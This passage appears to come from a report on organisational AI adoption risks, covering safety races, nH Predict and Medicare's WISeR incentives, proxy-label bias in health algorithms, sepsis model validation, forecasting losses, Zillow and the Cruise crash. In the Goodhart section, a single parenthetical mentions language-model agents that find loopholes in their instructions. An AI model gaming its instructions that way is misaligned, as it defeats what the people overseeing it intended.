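Teams choose a higher level of safety, *z*, when skill matters more (a larger *μ*), because cutting corners then helps them less. They choose a lower level when there are more teams (*n*) or more enmity between them (*e*). Once *μ* reaches *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 2:

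| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks with safety, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams can also increase the danger, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is high, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks with safety.

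These results depend on strong assumptions, namely that there is one winner, that each increase in safety reduces speed by the same amount, and that a disaster is equally bad for every team. The assumptions fit banks and hospitals less well. Two banks can both run fraud software, the second to adopt it may lose very little, and a failure at one bank falls mostly on that bank and its customers. In the model's terms, *e* is low, and when *e* is 0 nobody cuts safety. The model describes the companies that develop AI better than it describes the organisations that use it. It still matters to a hospital, which may buy its language model from a developer that shortened testing to release first.

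### How fast should adoption be?

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman examine how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that might prove harmful. In their model, many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may cause serious damage, and if it does, some sectors that have switched may be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people have reason to worry less. The best path is therefore to adopt the technology gradually, usually speeding up as confidence grows.

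In the model, if the possible damage from a technology is large and grows in proportion to its productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a more capable system does more damage if it goes wrong. Firms that bear only part of the damage do not follow the best adoption path. A single rule or tax for all sectors helps but is generally not enough, because sectors differ in how much damage they could suffer.

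The case for waiting depends heavily on how people learn about the danger. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, they can learn about it by waiting. The economist Joshua Gans argued in a 2025 article in *Economic Policy* that if harms come to light only through use, there is a case for adopting sooner, especially when adoption can be reversed. Both can be right about different parts of the same system. An insurer can compare software's predictions of how long patients will need care with thousands of past stays, without refusing anyone coverage, but it will not learn from this how its staff behave once managers judge them against the predictions.

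### The dispute over nH Predict

That is close to what patients' families say happened at UnitedHealth, a large American insurer. Its naviHealth business uses software called nH Predict to project how many days a patient will need in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The patients in this case have Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer provides Medicare benefits. An insurer generally saves money when a covered stay ends sooner, but the patient bears most of the harm if it ends too soon, so *s* is small.

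The families of two patients who had died sued in 2023. According to Becker's report *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, they allege that the tool overrode doctors' decisions and ended necessary care early, leaving families to pay for the care themselves. Their complaint also claimed that very few patients appeal, and that more than 90% of the refusals they did appeal were overturned. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this figure can't be taken as the error rate for all refusals. If few people appeal, the insurer also has no count of the mistakes among the refusals that went unchallenged.

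The health news site STAT reported that internal documents showed managers had set clinical staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days projected by the nH Predict software. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites that report and the company's reply that the tool is only a guide. In court, UnitedHealth calls it a "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

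No court has decided who is right. The judge dismissed several claims but let the contract claims continue, because the insurer had stated in its own documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is stronger than an allegation, but it does not show that the software alone caused the rise, because the insurer was also bringing in naviHealth's staff and procedures, which could have raised refusals on their own.

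The same order, issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's intended benefits, the savings it projected from buying naviHealth, staff incentives, and its internal AI Review Board's oversight, but not the source code or the data. These documents could show what the company expected to gain and whether it ever estimated how often patients would lose care they needed. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). The incentives in this case fit the adoption rule, but nobody outside the company yet knows whether they explain its decisions.

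### Medicare's payments for refusals

The incentives are public in Medicare's six-state trial of software-assisted approvals, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Technology companies review requests for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, and Medicare pays each company a share of the money saved by its refusals.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) explains how CMS calculates the company's payment. CMS starts with Medicare's average spending on the service in that area and subtracts a percentage for the claims that its contractors were already refusing before the trial. The company receives 25% of what is left if its quality score is 85% or more. It receives 95% of that amount for a score from 60% to 84%, and 90% for anything lower.

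Suppose a procedure costs Medicare $2,000 on average and the reduction is 5%. The company earns 25% of the remaining $1,900, or $475, for a refusal that stands, and nothing for an approval. With the worst possible quality score, it earns $427.50 for the refusal.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes several safeguards besides the clinician's review of every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like. The company bears the cost of each review but can be paid only once per patient for a given service, and it loses that payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits the decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the trial.

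These measures reduce but don't remove the incentive to refuse. Losing an appeal mostly puts the company back where it would have been if it had approved the request. If the company expects to lose half its refusals of a certain kind on appeal, each is still worth about $237 on average, less the cost of handling the dispute. Refusals that nobody contests are worth the full $475. The exemption rules add another incentive to refuse, because companies must exempt doctors who have at least 90% of their requests approved, over ten or more requests, and they earn nothing from exempt doctors. The threat of removal from the trial is probably a stronger deterrent than the quality factor.

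CMS's actuary had warned that the companies would have "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*. The advocacy newsletter opposes the trial, but the warning follows from the formula.

The launch was also rushed. CMS announced the trial in June 2025 and began it in January 2026. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, describes about 1,000 pages of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company responsible for the trial in Ohio, told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS kept to the date, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. This was a sensible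 fallback, since a wrongful approval costs only money.

Other problems did reach patients. CMS says companies should answer requests within 72 hours, but EFF found one that had waited 83 days. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. CMS noticed many of the problems early. Between January and March, it wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of refusals, Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*.

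Researchers could measure the savings within six months. Use of the targeted services fell by about 20% in the six states compared with other states, according to a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*, summarised in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. Steroid injections fell by about 15%. The researchers could not tell how much of the lost care patients had needed, which would require following the patients who went without it.

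As in the adoption rule, the companies in WISeR gain from refusals while patients bear most of the harm from wrong ones. WISeR gives less support to the idea that competition rushes adoption, because each company has a state to itself and CMS set the start date. Little is public about how the companies' AI works, and the same payment formula would tempt a company with only human reviewers to refuse too much. The software may matter mainly because it makes so many reviews affordable.

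### When organisations hold back

Banks have delegated far less than they would have if these pressures always prevailed. The Financial Stability Board finds that banks are adopting AI quickly in operations and risk management, but more cautiously in core financial decisions that affect customers directly, partly because they cannot fully explain how some models reach their results. The British survey in which only 2% of firms had broadly autonomous agents suggests similar caution.

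The adoption rule can account for this if *s* is large. A bank that harms its customers may have to compensate them, pay a fine and accept new limits on its business. If these penalties exceed the harm, *s* is above 1, and the bank may reject a system that would have benefited society. Managers may be even more cautious, because people tend to blame them more when a system they introduced fails than when one they inherited does.

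CMS also limited its exposure by starting with six states and a short list of services. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* predicted a modest first-year effect because those services make up a small share of Medicare's spending on outpatient and doctors' services. A small trial keeps *H* down while the organisation learns about *p*. This protection lasts only while the trial stays small, and CMS was considering adding cancer treatment and air ambulances in later years, according to a planning document that EFF obtained.

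Waiting to delegate also carries risks. The Financial Stability Board warns that a firm without AI may be less able to detect fraud, and adds that AI can help firms defend against cyber attacks. Before WISeR, Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which doctors use to treat wounds, had risen by nearly 700% in two years, and a government inspector general had raised concerns about fraud, CBS News reports in *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*.

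The adoption rule should therefore compare the new system with the one it replaces. The system in the earlier example saves £10 million a year and has a 2% yearly chance of a £1 billion failure, so it seemed to cost society a net £10 million a year. If the existing staff and procedures already have a 1.5% yearly chance of an equally bad failure, the new system adds only half a percentage point, or £5 million a year in expected harm, and society gains a net £5 million a year. An organisation that has never measured how often its existing process fails cannot make this comparison, so it may reject a good system or accept a bad one.

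## When the measured target differs from the outcome that matters

An automated system can pass careful testing and still be the wrong system if the test measured something other than what the organisation wanted. A lender, for example, wants borrowers who can afford their loans, but it records only who repaid, so someone who skipped meals to repay counts as a success. Repayment here is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters.

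### How a proxy gets into a model

To train a predictor, developers need a label *Y*, the quantity they want it to predict, recorded for each past case. They usually choose *Y* from data the organisation already holds, and it may differ from *H*, the outcome that matters. Training adjusts the model's formula to bring its predictions as close as possible to *Y*. If closeness is measured by average squared error, the best possible model predicts the average *Y* among cases with the same recorded features, *X*. The developers then test the model on cases they held back, again comparing its predictions with *Y*.

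Suppose *H* is how ill a patient is and *Y* is how ill the records show the patient to be. If the records understate illness by an amount *d* for one group of patients, then *Y* = *H* − *d* for that group, and a perfect model of *Y* will also understate the group's illness by *d*. More data and a better algorithm bring the predictions closer to *Y*, which improves the test score but does not correct for *d*, because *H* is not used in training or testing.

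A proxy that is right on average can still be wrong at the extremes, where organisations tend to act. If a proxy has a correlation of 0.6 with need and the relationship is linear, patients who score two standard deviations above average on the proxy are, on average, only 1.2 standard deviations above average on need. Some of them score high because the proxy happened to overstate their need.

Proxies can also get worse with use. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If UnitedHealth's managers did press staff to match nH Predict's projections, as STAT reported, the projections would look accurate whether or not patients were well enough to leave. (Language-model agents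 that find loopholes in their instructions raise a related problem.) In the best-documented medical case, though, the proxy was wrong before anyone treated it as a target.

### Cost of care in place of need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such software to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product. They had its inputs, its predictions and data on the patients' later health, which outside researchers seldom get.

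The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict their total medical costs for the following year. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider the programme for them. The data covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

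Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so the score did not accurately measure need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at the same scores. Yet their care cost nearly the same. At the median score, it cost $5,147 in the following year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. A developer who checked the software's cost predictions for racial bias would therefore have found almost none.

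The disparity arose because spending was lower for Black patients than for equally sick White patients, so an accurate prediction of cost understated Black patients' need. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, jobs and child care, and to evidence that distrust and discrimination also reduce the care Black patients receive.

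A simulation estimated the size of the effect by replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A new model could not be expected to raise the share as much, because the simulation used the patients' actual health, which nobody knows in advance.

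In a more realistic test, the researchers used the same method to train three new models on different labels, then looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
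| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubles the share of Black patients, even though all three labels look defensible and the models perform fairly similarly on the first two measures.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and also found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same scores, with 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total. It then worked with the researchers to replace cost with a label that combined cost and health, keeping the inputs and training process the same. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

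The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It comes from medical records, which omit undiagnosed illnesses. If Black patients see doctors less often, the true disparity may therefore be larger. The hospitals also assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme, an assumption the study did not test.

### Predicting what doctors already suspect

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the early symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient-record software, released a model that regularly scores every hospital patient's risk of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who later helped test the model, explained that Epic had labelled sepsis cases using billing codes and dated the onset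 from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The labels therefore recorded the sepsis that clinicians had noticed, at the time they noticed it, whereas a hospital wants a warning before then.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan's academic medical centre in 2018 and 2019. They used a definition of sepsis closer to the government's and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

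Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 6.6%. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model's sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it flagged) was 33%, and its specificity (the share of other stays it correctly left alone) was 83%. The share of alerts that were correct also depends on how common sepsis is:

(0.33 × 0.066) / (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) ≈ 12%.

The model caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and 6,128 of those alerts were false, about seven for every correct one.

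Even a correct alert adds little if the doctor is already treating the patient for sepsis. Only 183 of the alerts were for patients with sepsis who did not receive antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one the alert might have helped.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning that hospitals should do first, and that their threshold was low. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts but caught fewer than a third of the sepsis cases. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Singh thought Epic had used the wrong definition of sepsis, not that it had made an error in its analysis.

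The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 Michigan patients that separated the model's predictions by timing. Across predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that much of the model's apparent performance came from data reflecting that doctors already suspected sepsis.

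### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that used a clinical definition of sepsis as the label and let hospitals train it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version beat the old one at every site. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The new label probably explains part of the improvement, though Epic changed the type of model at the same time. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of alerts were correct.

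The new label, based on the Sepsis-3 definition, still depends on what clinicians do. Researchers count a patient as having a suspected infection only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If clinicians miss a patient's sepsis, the patient counts as healthy and any alert counts as a false alarm.

The choice of sepsis definition also changes the results. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version on 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. They compared those scores with three common definitions. The last column gives the share of alerts that were correct at a threshold balancing missed cases against false alarms.

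| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (the training label) | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

SEP-1 gives the best AUC, but a much smaller share of alerts are correct than under Sepsis-3, partly because fewer than half as many cases meet the SEP-1 definition.

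A model's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers score its predictions. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 31,951 hospital stays without training it on local patients. They first gave each stay a single score, as most studies do, using the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUC was 0.86. When they instead judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse experiences, the AUC fell to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. Training on local patients might have improved both results.

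None of these three studies measured whether the model saved lives. Dutta and colleagues describe an attempt to measure this, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on Epic's model. But that study identified sepsis from billing codes, so if the alerts led staff to record more mild cases, the death rate would have fallen even without any lives saved. A clinical trial could avoid this problem by counting deaths among all patients.

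### When the most accurate load forecast is the wrong one

Even when the label is exactly right, the target can be wrong if the measure of error treats all mistakes alike. Suppose an electricity supplier has to buy power a day ahead for a given hour. Each megawatt-hour (MWh) it buys but doesn't need costs it £10. Each one it is short costs £90, because it has to buy the power at the last minute.

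Let *q* be the amount it buys and *F*(*q*) the chance that demand turns out to be no more than *q*. One extra MWh goes to waste with probability *F*(*q*), which costs £10, and prevents a shortage with probability 1 − *F*(*q*), which saves £90. Buying more is worthwhile as long as 90(1 − *F*(*q*)) is greater than 10*F*(*q*). The supplier should therefore stop when

*F*(*q*) = 90 / (90 + 10) = 0.9.

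When a shortage costs nine times as much as a surplus, the best forecast is the 90th percentile of demand, the level that demand will stay below nine times out of ten. The best forecast depends on the ratio of the two costs, as does the cut-off for blocking a card payment.

If demand follows a bell curve with an average of 1,000 MWh and a standard deviation of 50, the two forecasts compare as follows.

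| | Average demand | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Amount bought | 1,000 MWh | 1,064 MWh |
| Average error in either direction | 40 MWh | 69 MWh |
| Average shortage | 20 MWh | 2.4 MWh |
| Average surplus | 20 MWh | 66 MWh |
| Average cost of errors | £1,995 | £877 |

A developer who ranked forecasting models by average error would choose the forecast with the smaller error, even though it costs more than twice as much as the other.

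Developers can avoid this by training the model with a penalty nine times as large for shortages as for surpluses. They can also keep forecasting average demand and have someone add a safety margin, much as grid operators hold reserve power. The danger is that a company connects a forecasting model directly to software that buys exactly the forecast amount, with nobody responsible for the margin.

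The ratio of nine also depends on a judgement about whose costs to count. The supplier's £90 leaves out most of what a blackout would cost its customers, so the best margin for society could be larger.

### What an average hides

An average error gives rare events very little weight, however serious they are. In a hypothetical year of 8,760 hours, forecasting model A is wrong by 20 MW in ordinary hours but falls 500 MW short in the ten coldest. Model B is wrong by 22 MW in ordinary hours and falls 100 MW short in those ten. The average error is about 20.5 MW for A and 22.1 MW for B, so A looks better. But a grid operator would be right to prefer B, because the ten coldest hours are when a shortage is most likely to leave homes without heat.

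Averages can hide differences between groups of people in the same way. In Tuttle and colleagues' study, the sepsis model caught 62% of cases overall but only 35% of cases in patients under 34. It caught 67% of cases in patients over 69, but it also flagged about a third of the patients in that age group who did not have sepsis.

The overall AUC was 0.86, but it was only 0.75 among patients over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases. An overall AUC rises when a model ranks a sick 80-year-old above a healthy 25-year-old, which any doctor could do. Dutta and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. About two thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home the same day, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Among emergency patients who were admitted, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall.

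Reporting results separately for each group helps, but the results for small groups are uncertain. Patients under 34 accounted for only 54 sepsis cases, so the 35% figure is based on about 19 correct alerts. The hospital also has to know which groups to look at and record the information that identifies them.

### People follow proxies too

One fair defense of automated systems is that people relied on proxy measures long before software did. England set emergency departments a target of dealing with patients within four hours, and researchers found that the number of patients leaving peaked sharply just before the limit. For years Britain judged train operators mainly on whether trains reached their final station within five or ten minutes of the timetable, which gave little weight to delays at stations along the way.

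In Obermeyer and colleagues' study, doctors made the final decision for most patients, and 19.2% of those who joined the programme were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%. This suggests that the doctors' review corrected very little of the problem. It doesn't show how the doctors would have chosen without the software, because they had seen its scores.

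A model's proxy can be easier to find than a person's because someone has to specify the label before training. Researchers can also run the model on thousands of past cases and compare patients with equal scores, but they cannot ask a doctor to reconsider thousands of patients under identical conditions. Finding a biased label may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity, which its developers tested on the same health-cost problem. It could identify which of three labels produced the least bias using data on 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

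The proxy is also easier to correct when changing one label changes every later decision, as the manufacturer's 84% reduction suggests. Changing the habits of thousands of doctors would take much longer.

These advantages depend on access and a better measure for comparison. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault because they had the software's predictions and the patients' medical records. A hospital may have no record of sepsis everyone missed. In that case, someone has to collect new evidence, for instance by having doctors review a random sample of patients the model did not flag.

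Correcting a model does not ensure that its users switch to the new version. Wong, Otles and colleagues published their results in 2021, and Epic released a replacement model the following year. According to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

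## When conditions differ from those the system was trained on

A model built to predict the right outcome can still fail when the cases it is used on differ from those in its training data. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. The model usually keeps producing scores in the same format, so staff may not notice the problem until bad decisions have accumulated.

### Three kinds of shift

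Let *X* be the recorded features of a case and *Y* the outcome. Let *P* denote probabilities in the training data and *Q* probabilities when the system is in use.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the same inputs still lead to the same outcomes:

*Q*(*X*) ≠ *P*(*X*), while *Q*(*Y* | *X*) = *P*(*Y* | *X*).

When a hospital opens a maternity ward, its risk model must score many more young women. The model may do badly if its training data included few of them, even though the illnesses are the same.

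In concept drift, the same inputs lead to different outcomes:

*Q*(*Y* | *X*) ≠ *P*(*Y* | *X*).

A cool Tuesday in April 2020 used less electricity than an equally cool Tuesday in April 2019, because offices and shops had closed.

In performative prediction, the system's own decisions change the data it later meets. If *θ* stands for the model in use and *D*(*θ*) for the data that result from using it, then

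*Q* = *D*(*θ*).

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues formalised how acting on a model's predictions can change the outcomes it predicts, as *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) recounts. They proposed the term "performative stability" for the point at which the predictions match the outcomes that follow from acting on them.

A stable model can still be harmful. Suppose a lender charges more interest when it predicts a higher chance of default, and the extra interest makes default more likely. The true chance of default is 4% plus 0.6 times the prediction. If the model predicts 4%, then 6.4% of borrowers default. After retraining it predicts 6.4%, and 7.8% default. With further retraining, both rates approach 10%, where they match because 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.10. The model is then accurate, but the lender's pricing has caused six in every ten defaults.

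Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved a general version of this. A forecaster can always find accurate predictions efficiently, no matter how they affect the data, but they are often undesirable. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* argues that organisations should stop looking for a stable point and instead keep supervising the system. The loan example supports at least the advice to stop looking for a stable point.

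### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow, an American property website, used price forecasts to buy houses. Its Zillow Offers programme estimated what a house would sell for some months later, subtracted fees and the cost of repairs and selling, and made the owner a cash offer. If the owner accepted, Zillow bought the house, renovated it and put it back on the market. Zillow could check a forecast only when the house sold.

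House prices rose very fast during the pandemic, and the rise slowed in the second half of 2021. A slowdown is enough to cause losses, even if prices never fall. If a model expects prices to rise by 1.5% a month for four months and they rise by only 0.5%, the house sells for about 4% less than forecast.

Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021, up from 3,805 in the second, and sold only 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported. In October it stopped signing new contracts and blamed a backlog of renovations and "operational capacity constraints", according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). About two weeks later it closed the programme and announced that it would cut a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, now gave a different reason, saying that the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we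 anticipated".

Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. It forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet bought but had presumably already signed contracts for. The home-buying business lost $381 million in the third quarter (Williams, 2021, *Zillow Flames Out of iBuying, Cites ‘Unpredictability’*).

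A rough calculation can separate the effect of the forecasting error from that of the decision to buy faster. The write-down was about $31,000 for each home bought in the quarter. Zillow hoped to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so the average error was about 8% of the price. At the second quarter's pace of buying, the same error per home would have cost about $120 million. On this estimate, faster buying accounts for about 60% of the write-down.

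Management's share may be larger, because the error partly depended on how eager Zillow was to buy. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2021 that managers had tried to catch up with a rival by raising offers. Even without that pressure, sellers are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Suppose every house is worth $400,000, and half the offers are $20,000 too high and half $20,000 too low. If every owner accepts a high offer and one in five accepts a low one, Zillow overpays by about $13,300 on average, even though its estimates are correct on average across all the houses it valued. A test on past sales would miss this, because the problem appears only when owners can choose whether to sell to Zillow.

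Zillow's estimates may also have moved the market. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) uses Zillow as an example of performative prediction because its published estimates affect house sale prices. Nobody has shown how much this effect contributed to the losses. The simplest explanation is that concept drift made the forecasts wrong, and management made the losses large by expanding before the company had sold the houses it already owned.

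### Forecasting electricity demand in a lockdown

Electricity companies faced a more sudden concept drift in March 2020. Électricité de France (EDF), the main French supplier, forecasts demand with a statistical model that adds the effects of temperature, time of year, day of the week and recent demand. Its average error is usually about 1%. In the first weeks of lockdown the error rose to about 5%, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand, according to EDF researchers Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*.

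In New York City, weekday electricity demand in the week of 30 March was 17.8% below the expected level at 8 a.m. but only 2.9% below it at midnight, according to state grid operator figures in *Impacts of COVID-19 on NYISO Demand* (Alonge, 2020). The morning peak also came later, as it does on a snow day. Lowering every forecast by the same percentage would therefore not have worked.

Many grid operators tried treating weekdays during the pandemic as weekends, holidays or snow days. The slides *Forecasting and Operation Challenges Under Coronavirus Conditions* (Alonge and Edelson, 2020) show that New York's operator ran a separate "COVID model" and compared its errors with those of the usual one. California's operator adjusted its models as conditions changed, but progress was slow. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020)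 reports that its average over-forecast rose from 1.28% in April 2019 to 5.39% in April 2020, despite manual corrections. In Germany, an average under-forecast of 3.51% became a slightly smaller over-forecast of 2.49%.

Obst and colleagues tested several corrections on the French data. The table shows the average percentage error of each.

| Method | Before lockdown | First month | Next seven weeks |
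|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Original model, treating every day as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Original model, adjusted using Italy's earlier lockdown | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Model that updates after each observation, with faster updating from 16 March | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Weighted combination of all the methods tested | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

Treating every day as a Saturday was less accurate on its own than making no adjustment, but it improved the combined forecast in the first month because it underestimated demand while the other methods overestimated it. The Italian data helped most in the first two days, before French data were available, and became misleading when Italian demand recovered sooner. Even the best method's error was twice its normal level in the first month. The researchers also had the benefit of hindsight, since they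 used recorded temperatures and knew the date of the break.

The forecasting errors cost money but did not cause blackouts. When a forecast is too high, the operator pays power stations to be ready and then does not need them. CAISO's *COVID-19 Impacts to California ISO Load & Markets* (2020) reported no effect on the reliability of California's grid. *Power forecasters struggle to find grid's 'new normal'* (Tomich, 2020) reported that operators in the American Midwest worried more about the recovery, when a model that had adjusted to low demand might underestimate demand as it rose. The operators had spare capacity and staff who knew why demand had fallen.

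### The Cruise collision

Sometimes a system responds wrongly because a single case is so unlike the usual ones. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet, causing severe injuries, according to Fortune (2024).

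Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause. Before the first collision, the software had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the car that hit her, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. After the robotaxi hit her, the software classified the impact as a side collision, so it pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

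Pulling over is reasonable after a minor side collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. It is dangerous if the system has misclassified the collision and someone is under the car. The rule for blocking card payments applies here too. If moving with a person trapped underneath is 10,000 times as bad as blocking the lane, the car should stay still whenever the chance of a trapped person is above about 1 in 10,000. A collision classifier that is right 99% of the time is far too inaccurate to justify moving, unless other sensors show that nobody is there.

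Other companies and regulators can learn from such a rare event only if the operator describes it fully. Fortune reported that Cruise shared a video of the crash with officials the next day, but at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledged that one reason the department gave was that the company had not disclosed, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise then paid the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators. Smith (2024) points out that both Cruise and General Motors were clients of the firm, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Cruise later dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce, according to Koopman (2024).

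### Four hospital models that got worse

The performance of hospital models can deteriorate without any dramatic event. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at one large health care organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four had passed testing before deployment, and nobody changed the models or their thresholds during the study.

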